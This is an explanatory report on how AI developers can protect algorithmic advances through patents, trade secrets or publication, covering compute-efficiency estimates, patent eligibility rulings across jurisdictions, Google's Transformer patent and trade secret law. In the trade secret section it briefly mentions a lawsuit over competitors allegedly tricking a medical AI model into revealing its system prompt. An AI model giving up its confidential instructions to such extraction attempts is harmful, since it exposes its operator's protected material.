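# Patents, Trade Secrets or Open Publication: How Best to Protect AI Algorithms from Theft and Foreign Appropriation

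## What is there to protect in an AI system, and from whom?

AI developers use legal and practical means to try to keep control of their technical methods. A developer that finds a better method can patent it, keep it secret or publish it. These options differ in who may use the method afterwards, and they differ more across national borders, because knowledge can spread abroad while patent and secrecy laws largely apply only within the country that made them.

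The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn from text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Developers train them in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. During reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as intended. Both stages run on large numbers of specialised chips. Researchers call this computing effort "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. An algorithmic advance is a new method of building, training or running a model that gives better results or needs less compute.

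Theft is taking an advance unlawfully, such as by copying files in breach of a duty or breaking into a computer. Foreign appropriation is any use of an advance by a foreign firm or state without the developer's consent, whether or not anyone broke a law. For example, a foreign laboratory appropriates an advance without stealing it if it reads an American patent and uses the method in a country where the inventor holds no patent.

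### What a rival could take

Suppose a developer finds a training method that cuts the computing cost of training a model from $300 million to $100 million. The developer now has several things that would be valuable to a rival, and they differ enormously in size.

The smallest thing to protect is the idea. It may take two sentences to explain, and an engineer can memorise it and leave the building without a trace. A real idea of about the same worth is the Chinchilla rule, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. Under this rule, a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion, whereas earlier advice had favoured enlarging the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) credits that change with a 3.7-fold saving in compute at the scale of 2023 models.

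The recipe is the idea worked out in detail: the exact settings, the order of the steps, the mix of training text and the record of what failed. The written part takes up a few megabytes of documents and configuration files, and the rest exists only as a team's habits. The record of failures is valuable because a rival who has it can skip those experiments. Recipes also vary widely within a single developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared models from ten major developers. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. Some of that gap may come from models tuned for a particular subject.

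Source code is the algorithm in a form that a machine can run. Someone can copy it onto a memory stick in minutes, but a company that logs access to its files has some chance of finding out.

Training data is far bulkier. Ten trillion tokens (fragments of words, about four characters each) take up about 40 terabytes as plain text. Much of it is from the public web, so its value comes largely from selecting and cleaning it, and the programs that do this are small. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much the choice of data matters by training models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs, so the ratio may not hold at that scale.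 A filter for training text is also a method, so a developer can patent it, keep it secret or publish it.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A model with a trillion of them, at two bytes each, makes a two-terabyte file, which takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Security staff can look for a transfer of that size. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without knowing how it was made. But the weights do not contain the method used to make the model, so a thief who copies them from the developer in the example gets one finished model and must still pay the full cost of training the next.

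The last thing to protect is the design of the computing cluster, which covers how the chips connect, how the software divides the work among them, and how a run recovers when a chip fails. A rival can easily copy the drawings and programs but still has to buy the chips.

Model weights, which are large files, have tended to be better secured than algorithmic secrets, which take up little space. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat the two as separate assets and judge that protection of the secrets is probably more neglected. Writing in May 2025, they described algorithmic secrets as poorly secured and easily moved across borders. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. Leading developers do guard such information from outsiders. When the independent evaluator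 METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was withholding confidential material that might help competing developers move faster.

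### How much the algorithms matter

A stolen method is worth much only if progress in AI depends on more than buying chips. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress in recent years has been fast enough to dominate the growth in what models can do, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the post. The post included the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, which Kaplan said laboratories rarely share. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data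 and reinforcement learning all use it.

According to Anthropic's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on the company's index of general capability rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The improvement came from what Anthropic did after pretraining, which shows how much of a model's ability can depend on steps that outsiders never see. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

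Mertens and colleagues reached a different result when they analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from compute, from progress shared across the field, and from the developer's own "secret sauce". At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The training compute of the best models had grown almost 5,000-fold, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5. But among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others.

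The two accounts conflict less than they seem. The data from Mertens and colleagues end before the models Kaplan mainly had in mind, and their formula estimates compute from the size of the model and its training text, so it mostly omits reinforcement learning. Their best model in the final period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model. It scores 137 on Anthropic's index, while OpenAI's o3, which predicts text less well but had far more reinforcement learning, scores 149. By 2026 the case that methods matter was stronger than the older data suggest. The gains from compute and methods also multiply. A method that cuts the compute needed for training to a third helps a rival's training as much as tripling its stock of chips, which matters most to a country that cannot buy the chips it wants.

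How quickly such a saving loses its value depends on how quickly everyone else improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. It estimates that capability rises by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute when the method stays the same, and that capability at the frontier rises by 0.297 points a year when compute is held fixed. The compute needed to reach the same level therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. The uncertainty is very wide, from no saving at all to a factor of 50, mainly because the first estimate rests on only three families of models, all from Meta.

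Other estimates differ. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older figure of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and itself arrives at 16- to 60-fold for the cost of reaching a level that some earlier model had already reached. That last measure is the one closest to a rival's position. If costs fall by a factor r each year, the field needs ln 3 / ln r years to match a threefold saving by other means:

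| Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Time for the field to gain a threefold saving |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months |
| 6-fold | 7 months |
| 16-fold | 5 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months |

So the lead in the example is worth roughly three months to a year of general progress. It may last longer, because the developer can add its secret method to whatever the rest of the field has found. But combined savings can be smaller than the separate savings imply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of known improvements in small models, the joint gain was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They also found that the largest historical gains grow with the amount of computing used, so a thief with a small cluster may get much less than the threefold saving the inventor gets.

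All this assumes that improvements spread, which secrecy may prevent. In the economic model in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders in the long run because everyone benefits from better algorithms. Proprietary data and secret methods could slow this catch-up substantially, but not stop it as long as some progress is shared.

### Patent, trade secret and open publication

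A patent is a right, granted by a government for a limited time and within its own territory, to stop others from using an invention. In return, the inventor publishes how the invention works. The right holds even against someone who found the same method independently, but does not cover prior art, meaning whatever was already public when the inventor applied. To patent the threefold saving, the developer would have to describe the method in a document that rivals everywhere can read.

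A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Protection requires no registration and has no fixed term. The law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the secret by improper means. It permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to find out how it works. If the secret becomes public, protection ends, even if the person who revealed it broke the law.

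Open publication means releasing a method, code or weights so that anyone can read or use them. A company can release one without the others. It may publish a model's weights but not how it trained them, or describe a method in a paper but keep the code. Publication gives up exclusive use, but it also creates prior art, which prevents a later applicant from patenting the same thing. Much of the field's progress came from published work. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the Chinchilla rule. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published both. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate extrapolates from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

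A developer can also mix the three, for instance by patenting one component and keeping its settings secret.

### How an advance reaches a foreign rival

| Route | What the rival does | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Studies papers, patents, or code and weights that the developer released | Yes, though use may infringe a patent where one is in force |
| Hiring | Employs someone who worked on the method | Yes, unless the recruit brings files or reveals secrets |
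| Independent discovery | Finds the method through its own experiments | Yes under trade secret law, but no excuse under patent law |
| Questioning the model | Sends it many questions and learns from the answers, or trains another model on them (distillation) | Disputed |
| Insider | Gets an employee or contractor to copy files or pass on secrets | No |
| Break-in | Enters the developer's computers without permission | No |

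Ideas can leave a company by almost any of these routes, but unreleased weights can leave only through an insider or a break-in, which is one reason they are easier to guard. Under American law, stealing a trade secret is economic espionage, a more serious crime than ordinary trade secret theft, if the insider or intruder intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent.

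Who the rival is also matters. A foreign company that sells to American customers has contracts, revenue and perhaps offices that an American court can reach. A company that sells only at home has little that the court can reach, and a state intelligence service has even less.

### Three tests

Protection against foreign appropriation comes down to three questions:

1. Does the choice stop a rival from learning the advance?
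2. Does it stop a rival that has learned the advance from using it?
3. If the rival uses it anyway, does the developer have a remedy that reaches abroad, such as damages it can collect or an order that a foreign firm must obey?

Protection can be useful even if it only delays a rival or brings in a licence fee. A six-month delay is valuable when the whole lead lasts a year or less. Unauthorised use can also be hard to prove. If a foreign laboratory applies the threefold saving inside its own data centre and sells access to the finished model, customers see a cheap, capable model but not the training run. The developer cannot see the training run either, yet it would have to prove in court how the laboratory made the model.

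## What does a patent on an AI algorithm protect, and what does it give away?

The two main parts of a patent application are the description, which explains how the invention works, and the claims, numbered sentences that define what others may not do without the owner's permission. Rivals anywhere can learn from the description, but the claims bind them only where a patent office has granted the patent.

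### From filing to grant

Suppose the developer whose training method cuts the cost of a run from $300 million to $100 million applies for an American patent. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) checks whether the method is eligible, meaning that the law allows patents on that kind of invention. The method must also be new compared with the prior art and not obvious to a skilled engineer. European and Chinese offices call non-obviousness "inventive step."

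The description must enable a skilled engineer to carry out the invention without undue experimentation. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), "The more one claims, the more one must enable." A claim to every variant of the training method therefore needs a much fuller description than a claim to one version. The developer does not have to disclose its record of failed experiments. US law requires inventors to describe the best version they know, but since 2011 courts have had no power to cancel a patent because the inventor withheld it. In practice, a developer can patent the method and keep its best settings and mix of training text secret, provided that a skilled reader could still make the method work.

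The statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *35 USC 122* requires the USPTO to keep an application confidential at first, then publish it promptly after 18 months from the earliest filing date. Until shortly before publication, the developer can withdraw the application and keep its contents secret. Publication ends that secrecy, even if the examiner later rejects every claim.

A patent owner can sue for infringement only after the patent is granted, often two years or more after filing. The owner can then also claim a reasonable royalty for use of the invention between publication and grant, if the user knew of the published application and the claims stayed substantially the same. Protection normally ends 20 years after filing.

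On the estimates given earlier, the field would match a threefold saving by other means in three months to a year, which is less than the eighteen months before publication. The method may therefore have lost much of its lead by the time it is published. Publication still helps rivals who found a different improvement in the meantime, because they can now add this one.

### Secrecy at home or protection abroad

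An applicant can ask the USPTO not to publish its application. According to the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, the applicant must certify at filing that it has not sought and will not seek a patent on the same invention in another country, or under an international agreement, that publishes applications after 18 months. China, Japan and the European Patent Office (EPO) all publish on that schedule. If the applicant later files abroad, it must notify the USPTO within 45 days or its American application lapses.

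A nonpublication request keeps the method secret until the patent is granted, and permanently if the office refuses the patent. But the USPTO publishes the full description when it grants a patent, and foreign offices then treat that description as prior art. From that day, a laboratory in China can read the method and use it at home without owing anything. A developer worried mainly about foreign rivals therefore gets a longer period of secrecy, but no protection after that in the countries where those rivals work.

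### Eligibility in the United States

American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics. Every AI algorithm is mathematical, so a patent claim on one has to pass the two-step test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). A judge first decides whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If so, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" in the rest of the claim that makes it significantly more than the idea. Running the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough.

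The Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all American patent appeals, first applied this test to machine learning patents in April 2025, according to *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to draw up maps showing which programmes a broadcaster airs in each area. The court invalidated the patents because they applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data without disclosing any improvement to the models. It added that machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology", according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025), which also reported that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case. In *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications*,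 Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues (2025) expected the ruling to make businesses consider secrecy more seriously.

Later panels have followed *Recentive*. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit rejected a machine learning patent that a technology company had asserted against Amazon, as Mealey's *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (2026) reported. In July it decided *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, about software that judges from photographs whether an orthodontic aligner fits. One claim required training on more than a thousand images of teeth, but the judges regarded training on suitable data as a normal part of machine learning. The patents' descriptions also weakened the owner's case, because they let the user pick the network from lists of well-known ones, including some by Google and Microsoft. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*,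 another law firm's analysis, points out that the decision does not bind later panels and leaves room for patents on improvements to machine learning itself.

The threefold saving would be an improvement of that kind, since it changes how training works rather than applying it to a new subject. The closest precedent is the patent office's handling of a Google application for a way to train one model on a series of tasks without "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning a new task erases an old one. The USPTO's appeal board rejected the claims in March 2025 as an abstract mathematical algorithm and later cited *Recentive* in refusing to reconsider, as Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) recounts. In September, a review panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, threw out the eligibility rejection.

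*Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added that decision to the manual that examiners follow. Examiners first check that the description has enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise an improvement in technology. A bare assertion that the method is better does not count. They then check that the claim includes the components or steps that produce the improvement. Google's description passed because it explained how the training protected earlier knowledge while using less storage and a simpler system.

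However, the ruling did not give Google its patent. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* notes that the panel left in place a separate finding that the invention was obvious.

The board has since begun to overturn more of examiners' eligibility rejections. Crouch (2026), in *PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires*, found that it overturned between 8% and 12% in most months of 2024 and early 2025, then 18% in October 2025 and 29% in November. Applicants still lost most of these appeals. Borella and DeGroft (2026) report that the board upheld 84.9% of the rejections over the whole of 2025. In April 2026 Squires updated the guidance on sworn statements, which applicants can use to show that experts would see a technological advance in the application's description.

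None of this binds a court. Glass and Keane (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, wrote that the patent office was becoming more permissive while the Federal Circuit still applied *Alice* rigorously. The Supreme Court left that split in place on 16 November 2026, when it denied two more petitions about eligibility, according to Brachmann (2026), in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*. Congress could change the test through the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which a Senate committee was due to examine in July 2026, according to Osenga (2026), who supported the bill in *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility*.

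Because of this split, an AI developer risks losing both secrecy and patent protection. The USPTO may grant a patent and publish the method, and a judge may invalidate the claims years later.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Patent Convention excludes "programs for computers" as such, but the European Patent Office (EPO) considers a claim to avoid this exclusion if it involves even ordinary hardware. The inventive step test is harder to pass, because the examiner disregards every feature that makes no technical contribution. Under the EPO's guidelines, a mathematical method contributes if it serves a specific technical purpose, such as recognising objects in images, or if it is designed for the internal workings of a particular computer. Sorting texts by their content alone does not count as a technical purpose. A scheme for dividing a training run among chips would therefore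 probably do better at the EPO than a general method for making language models write well.

A saving in compute is not enough on its own either. In 2022 an EPO appeal board considered a neural network with fewer connections than usual (decision T 702/20). The applicant argued that it needed less storage and computation. The board replied that a network with fewer connections is a different network and learns differently, so the savings alone were not a technical effect. The developer in the example would probably need to show that its $100 million run produces as good a model as the $300 million one.

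Britain used a stricter test for almost 20 years. Emotional Perception AI wanted a patent on a neural network that recommends music and other files by the emotional response they create, and the British patent office refused the application because it saw the network as a mere computer program. On 11 February 2026 the UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) replaced the British test with the EPO's. The judges held that a neural network is a computer program whatever machine it runs on, but that the claims still described an invention because the network needs hardware. They called this a very low hurdle. Instead of granting the patent, the court sent the application back to the office to filter out the non-technical features and examine the rest, which no British tribunal had done before.

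China's revised patent examination guidelines, effective 1 January 2026, require examiners to consider the algorithm and the technical features together, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025). The guidelines give two examples. In one, an applicant trains a model to count ships in photographs, but an earlier document describes the same steps for counting fruit on trees. The method lacks an inventive step because the applicant changed nothing in the model or its training. In the other, an applicant grades scrap steel from pictures of jumbled, overlapping pieces, and rearranges the network's layers to pick out edges and textures. This method does have an inventive step, because the rearrangement makes the grading more accurate and no earlier document suggests it.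 *AI inventiveness under China's amended Patent Examination Guidelines*, by the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk, describes the new approach as often stricter than the old one and broadly similar to the European Patent Office's.

The guidelines also specify how much an applicant has to reveal. For an invention in building or training a model, the description should generally give the model's necessary modules, layers or connections and the "specific steps and parameters required for training". In one example, the description of a system that predicts cancer from blood tests and a photograph of the face is inadequate because it doesn't specify which of the dozens of blood measurements matter and offers no data showing that the predictions work. In another, the description is adequate even though it doesn't state where one network sits inside another, because both are well known and a skilled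 reader could place the inner one anywhere. So an applicant can leave out what every engineer knows but has to explain the new part, which is the part a foreign rival gains most from reading.

### Google's patent on the Transformer

Google researchers published the Transformer design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which reported better machine translation with much less training time. Google had applied for a patent 20 days earlier.

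| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | Google files a provisional application, a placeholder that secures a date |
| 12 June 2017 | The researchers post their paper |
| 4 August 2017 | Google files a second provisional application |
| 23 May 2018 | Google files an international application, which lets it seek patents in many countries |
| 28 June 2018 | Google files the American application that becomes patent 10,452,978 |
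| 3 September 2019 | Google files a continuation, with the same description and new claims |
| 26 December 2019 | The USPTO publishes the continuation |
| 21 July 2020 | The USPTO grants the continuation as patent 10,719,764 |

It mattered that Google filed before the paper came out, because European and Chinese offices generally count an inventor's own earlier paper against a later application. American law gives the inventor a year after publishing to file. Google gave up no secrecy by patenting, since the paper came out 17 months before the 18-month rule would have forced publication of the application.

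The patent *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) has 18 claims. The main one covers a computer system running a decoder, the part of the network that produces output one piece at a time. At each position, the decoder applies a mechanism called self-attention to the earlier positions. It computes a query for the current position and a key and a value for each earlier position, then uses them together to update the current position. In the usual form of self-attention, the network compares the query with each key to set how much weight each value gets. Of two further claims, one covers storage media that hold such a program and the other covers the method of processing an input in this way.

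The main claim is broad. It does not require an encoder, the part of the original Transformer that read the sentence to be translated, and most current language models have no encoder. The claim covers running the network, and none of the 18 claims mentions training. Anyone who operates a matching system in the United States could therefore infringe, wherever the model was trained.

A defendant could respond that the claims cover abstract mathematics under *Alice*, and could also point to earlier research on attention. The examiner cited several such papers, including one on self-attention that other researchers had posted roughly eleven weeks before Google's first filing.

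Google kept adding to the patent family. *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* is also the title of a Canadian patent by Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, which is granted and in force, and of a further American application that Google filed in January 2024 (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2024). Google had earlier sought separate protection for models without an encoder in *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues, 2020). The 2020 patent should run until about May 2038 if Google pays the fees.

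Meanwhile most AI developers, including OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, built on the Transformer design. The T in OpenAI's GPT stands for "transformer". Google released its Transformer code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users a patent licence for that code but ends it if they sue anyone claiming that the code infringes a patent. A company that wrote its own version from the paper cannot rely on that licence.

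As of 2025, Google was not publicly known to have sued anyone over the Transformer patents. It may still have gained something from them through private licences or threats, which would not appear in court records. But the patents did not visibly slow any foreign laboratory. Researchers in China could read the paper in June 2017, three years before Google had a patent on the decoder that it could enforce, even in the United States.

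### Proving that a rival uses the method

A patent owner has to show that a rival carries out every element of at least one claim. How hard this is depends on what the claim covers. When a claim covers the design of a network, as Google's does, an engineer can check the rival's design directly if the rival has released its model's weights and the code to run them. If the rival only sells the model's answers, the engineer has to infer the design from them.

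Use of a patented training method is harder still to detect, because the patent owner can't see the training and the finished weights rarely show which procedure produced them. Barnes & Thornburg raised this problem about the *Desjardins* claims, which cover a way of training. The developer with the threefold saving might suspect that a cheap model was trained with its method, but better data or a different shortcut could explain the low price equally well.

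In an American lawsuit, a patent owner can demand the defendant's documents and source code, but it needs enough facts at the start to make the accusation plausible. This helps much less when the records are in China, because the country's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give foreign courts data stored there without official approval. If the patent covers a process for making a product, an American judge can presume infringement when the owner shows that the defendant's product was substantially likely to have been made by that process, and that it made a reasonable but unsuccessful effort to discover the process actually used. The defendant must then prove that it used a different process. This rule applies to an AI model only if the model counts as a product.

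### Where an American patent stops

An American patent covers making, using, selling or offering to sell the invention in the United States, and importing it. Training a model in China by the patented method does not infringe the American patent. To stop that, the developer needs to hold a Chinese patent and enforce it in a Chinese court.

Section 271(g) of the Patent Act makes it an infringement to import, sell or use in the United States a product made abroad by a process patented in the United States. If a model counts as such a product, a developer could block models trained abroad by its patented method. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), however, which concerned research data about drugs, the Federal Circuit limited the rule to physical goods and excluded information. A federal trial court later accepted in *CNET v. Etilize* (2007) that an electronic product catalogue could qualify. A file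 of model weights is more like the catalogue than the research data, because customers use it as a working article. But the Federal Circuit's wording suggests that weights would not qualify, and its rulings have more authority than a trial court's.

The US International Trade Commission can order customs officers to stop infringing goods, but its power does not extend to digital files sent over the internet. The Federal Circuit held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a case about digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan, that such files are not imported "articles" under the commission's authority.

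A US patent is harder to enforce against a company that sells access to a model from abroad than against one that imports a copy. The customer types a question in Chicago, a computer in China runs the model, and only the answer enters the United States. Under *Bayer*, that answer probably doesn't count as an imported product, because it is information. The owner of a patent on the system could cite *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005), about BlackBerry email that passed through a relay in Canada. The Federal Circuit held that customers used the whole system in the United States because they controlled it and benefited from it there. But the patented system included the BlackBerry handsets, which were in the United States. The court also held that using a patented method doesn't infringe the patent if even one step takes place abroad.

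| What the foreign developer does | Patent on the training method | Patent on the running model |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and sells in China only | No infringement | No infringement |
| Trains in China, runs the model on American servers | Only if a model counts as a product | Infringement |
| Trains in China, releases weights that an American company runs | Only if a model counts as a product | Infringement by the American company |
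| Trains in China, answers American customers from there | Probably no infringement | Unsettled, and difficult for the owner |

When a foreign developer releases its weights, the patent owner's easiest target is an American company that uses them, which may also be one of the owner's customers. The foreign developer can be liable too if it knew of the patent and encouraged the infringing use, but collecting damages is harder if it has no American assets. The drafting of the claims therefore matters. A developer that patents only its training method may own a right that foreign firms can easily avoid, while a claim to a feature of the finished model still applies when the model is sold or used in the United States.

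### What patent counts show

China leads the world in AI patent filings by a wide margin. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions with at least one patent filing between 2014 and 2023. More than 38,000 came from inventors in China.

| Inventors' location | Generative AI inventions, 2014–2023 |
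|---|---|
| China | over 38,000 |
| United States | 6,276 |
| South Korea | 4,155 |
| Japan | 3,409 |
| India | 1,350 |

The figures show that Chinese companies and institutes file far more often and that many of them work on generative AI, but not whose algorithms are better. The agency counts an invention once an application is public, whether or not any office grants a patent, and a trivial variation counts as much as the Transformer. Tencent had the most inventions and Ping An, an insurance company, came second, which suggests that a good share of the filings concern uses of AI in particular businesses. The count also leaves out everything developers keep secret, so a laboratory that hides its best training methods would look weak in these statistics.

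A Chinese patent filing does not by itself protect anything outside China. It can still matter to an American company that trains models or sells products there, and American engineers, like anyone else, can read the published description.

### What a patent does that secrecy cannot

A patent can be enforced even against people who discover the method independently. This matters in AI because many teams run similar experiments starting from the same published work, and two of them may well reach the same result within months. If the earlier team keeps its method secret and the later team patents it, the later team can enforce the patent against the earlier one. Leads in AI last months, but American law protects the earlier team only if it had used the method commercially in the United States for at least a year before the later team applied for the patent or published the method.

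A patent also stays as strong after a leak, whether an engineer takes the method to a competitor or someone posts it online. The owner has to prove only that the competitor uses the method, not how the competitor learned of it. This helps most with an idea short enough to memorise.

Patents are also easier to trade. A buyer can study the method before paying, because knowing it gives no right to use it. Two companies can settle or avoid disputes by licensing their patents to each other, and a small developer without a data centre can earn royalties from a large developer. A foreign firm that wants American customers and has American assets to lose also has reason to pay for a licence or design its model differently, even if no court could stop the training run in its own country.

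A patent's long term is worth little for an ordinary improvement that the field overtakes within a year. But a few methods stay in use much longer. The Transformer was still the basis of leading language models nine years after Google's first filing, when the patent had more than a decade left to run.

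## What does trade secret law protect, and where does it stop?

Trade secret protection requires no application or publication, but the owner can sue only those who obtained, disclosed or used the secret wrongfully. American companies have relied on secrecy more since 2016, when Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which let owners sue under federal law. Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, puts the number of trade secret cases in US courts at more than 1,200 a year.

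### What the owner has to prove

The DTSA covers "all forms and types" of technical and business information, according to the text in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) database of laws. To win a case, an owner has to identify the secret and prove that secrecy makes it valuable, that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it, and that it was misappropriated. An AI developer might want to protect its model weights, its training recipe, its record of failed experiments, or its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything).

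*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a growing number of courts expect the owner to identify the secret with "sufficient particularity" in its first filing. Weights and system prompts meet this test easily, because each is a specific file or text. A training recipe is harder to identify, because much of it is standard practice or comes from published papers. The owner has to separate out its own contribution, although an unusual combination of known steps can also qualify. A written log of failed experiments is specific enough, but a general claim to "what our team learned" from them probably isn't.

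The information must also have value because others do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. Unreleased weights clearly qualify, because a rival without them would have to train its own model. A recipe qualifies as long as other laboratories have not already arrived at the same steps. A record of failed experiments can qualify too. China once required a secret to have "practical utility", which made failed experiments hard to protect. It dropped that condition in 2017, according to *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) on the legal blog China IPR.

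System prompts have the most doubtful claim to trade secret protection. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued two competitors for allegedly tricking its model into revealing its system prompt, which it called a "crown jewel." *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post by law professor Camilla Hrdy on the blog Written Description, discusses the dispute. If a few simple questions can extract a prompt, a court may decide that the prompt was easy to find out or that the company did too little to protect it.

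Reasonable measures usually mean confidentiality agreements, restricted access and monitoring of downloads. Hrdy writes that courts are highly deferential to such measures, including terms of use that restrict what customers may do with a product. The measures don't have to stop a determined thief, so a developer can meet the legal requirement and still be easy for a foreign intelligence service to steal from.

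Misappropriation is usually the hardest element to prove. An owner can show that a company acquired the secret when it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it by improper means such as theft, bribery or hacking. Alternatively, the owner can show that the company disclosed or used the secret when it knew, or had reason to know, that it came from someone who stole it or had a duty to keep it confidential. If a rival has a copy of the weights, an expert can compare the two files. If it has the recipe, the evidence is in its training code and logs. If it has the failure record, its use may leave no trace, because the rival simply skips the experiments that failed.

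### Do developers claim too much?

Hrdy and another law professor, John Villasenor, have each found that AI companies tend to claim secrecy for things that do not qualify, according to Beck Reed Riden. Villasenor argues that a company cannot claim what its algorithm does as a secret if it cannot explain what the algorithm does. Elon Musk's company xAI made a broad claim when it sued OpenAI over secrets that allegedly included the whole source code of its Grok model, the cabling and cooling of its data centres, supplier prices and product plans.

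Companies have reasons to claim trade secrets broadly. The legal definition is wide, and an owner that has just discovered a theft may not know which files the rival will use. Hrdy also thinks that secrecy often suits AI algorithms, code, training data and weights better than patents do, because these are easy to hide and patents on them would be hard to enforce. The dispute is therefore more about how much of a product AI developers can claim as a trade secret than about whether they have trade secrets at all.

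The professors have the better argument about material that customers can see or easily extract, and about techniques that are common across the industry. A confidentiality agreement does not turn a published training method into a secret. Unreleased weights and a detailed, unpublished recipe are much safer to claim as secrets. An owner that adds weaker claims gives the defendant more to attack, and may have to pay the defendant's legal fees if a judge finds that the owner sued in bad faith.

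### American, European and Chinese law

| Law | What someone who receives the secret must have known or intended | Main remedies or maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act (civil) | Knew or had reason to know that it came from a thief or a breach of confidence | Court order to stop; compensation; up to twice that amount again if the conduct was wilful and malicious |
| US theft of trade secrets (criminal) | Knew it was stolen, intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer harm | 10 years in prison; company fine of $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
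| US economic espionage (criminal) | Knew it was stolen, and intended or knew that a foreign government or its agent would benefit | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine; company fine of $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
| EU directive of 2016 (civil) | Knew or ought to have known that it came from someone using or disclosing it unlawfully | Court order to stop; compensation |
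| China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Knew or should have known of the wrongdoing | Compensation of up to five times the loss or profit; fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) |

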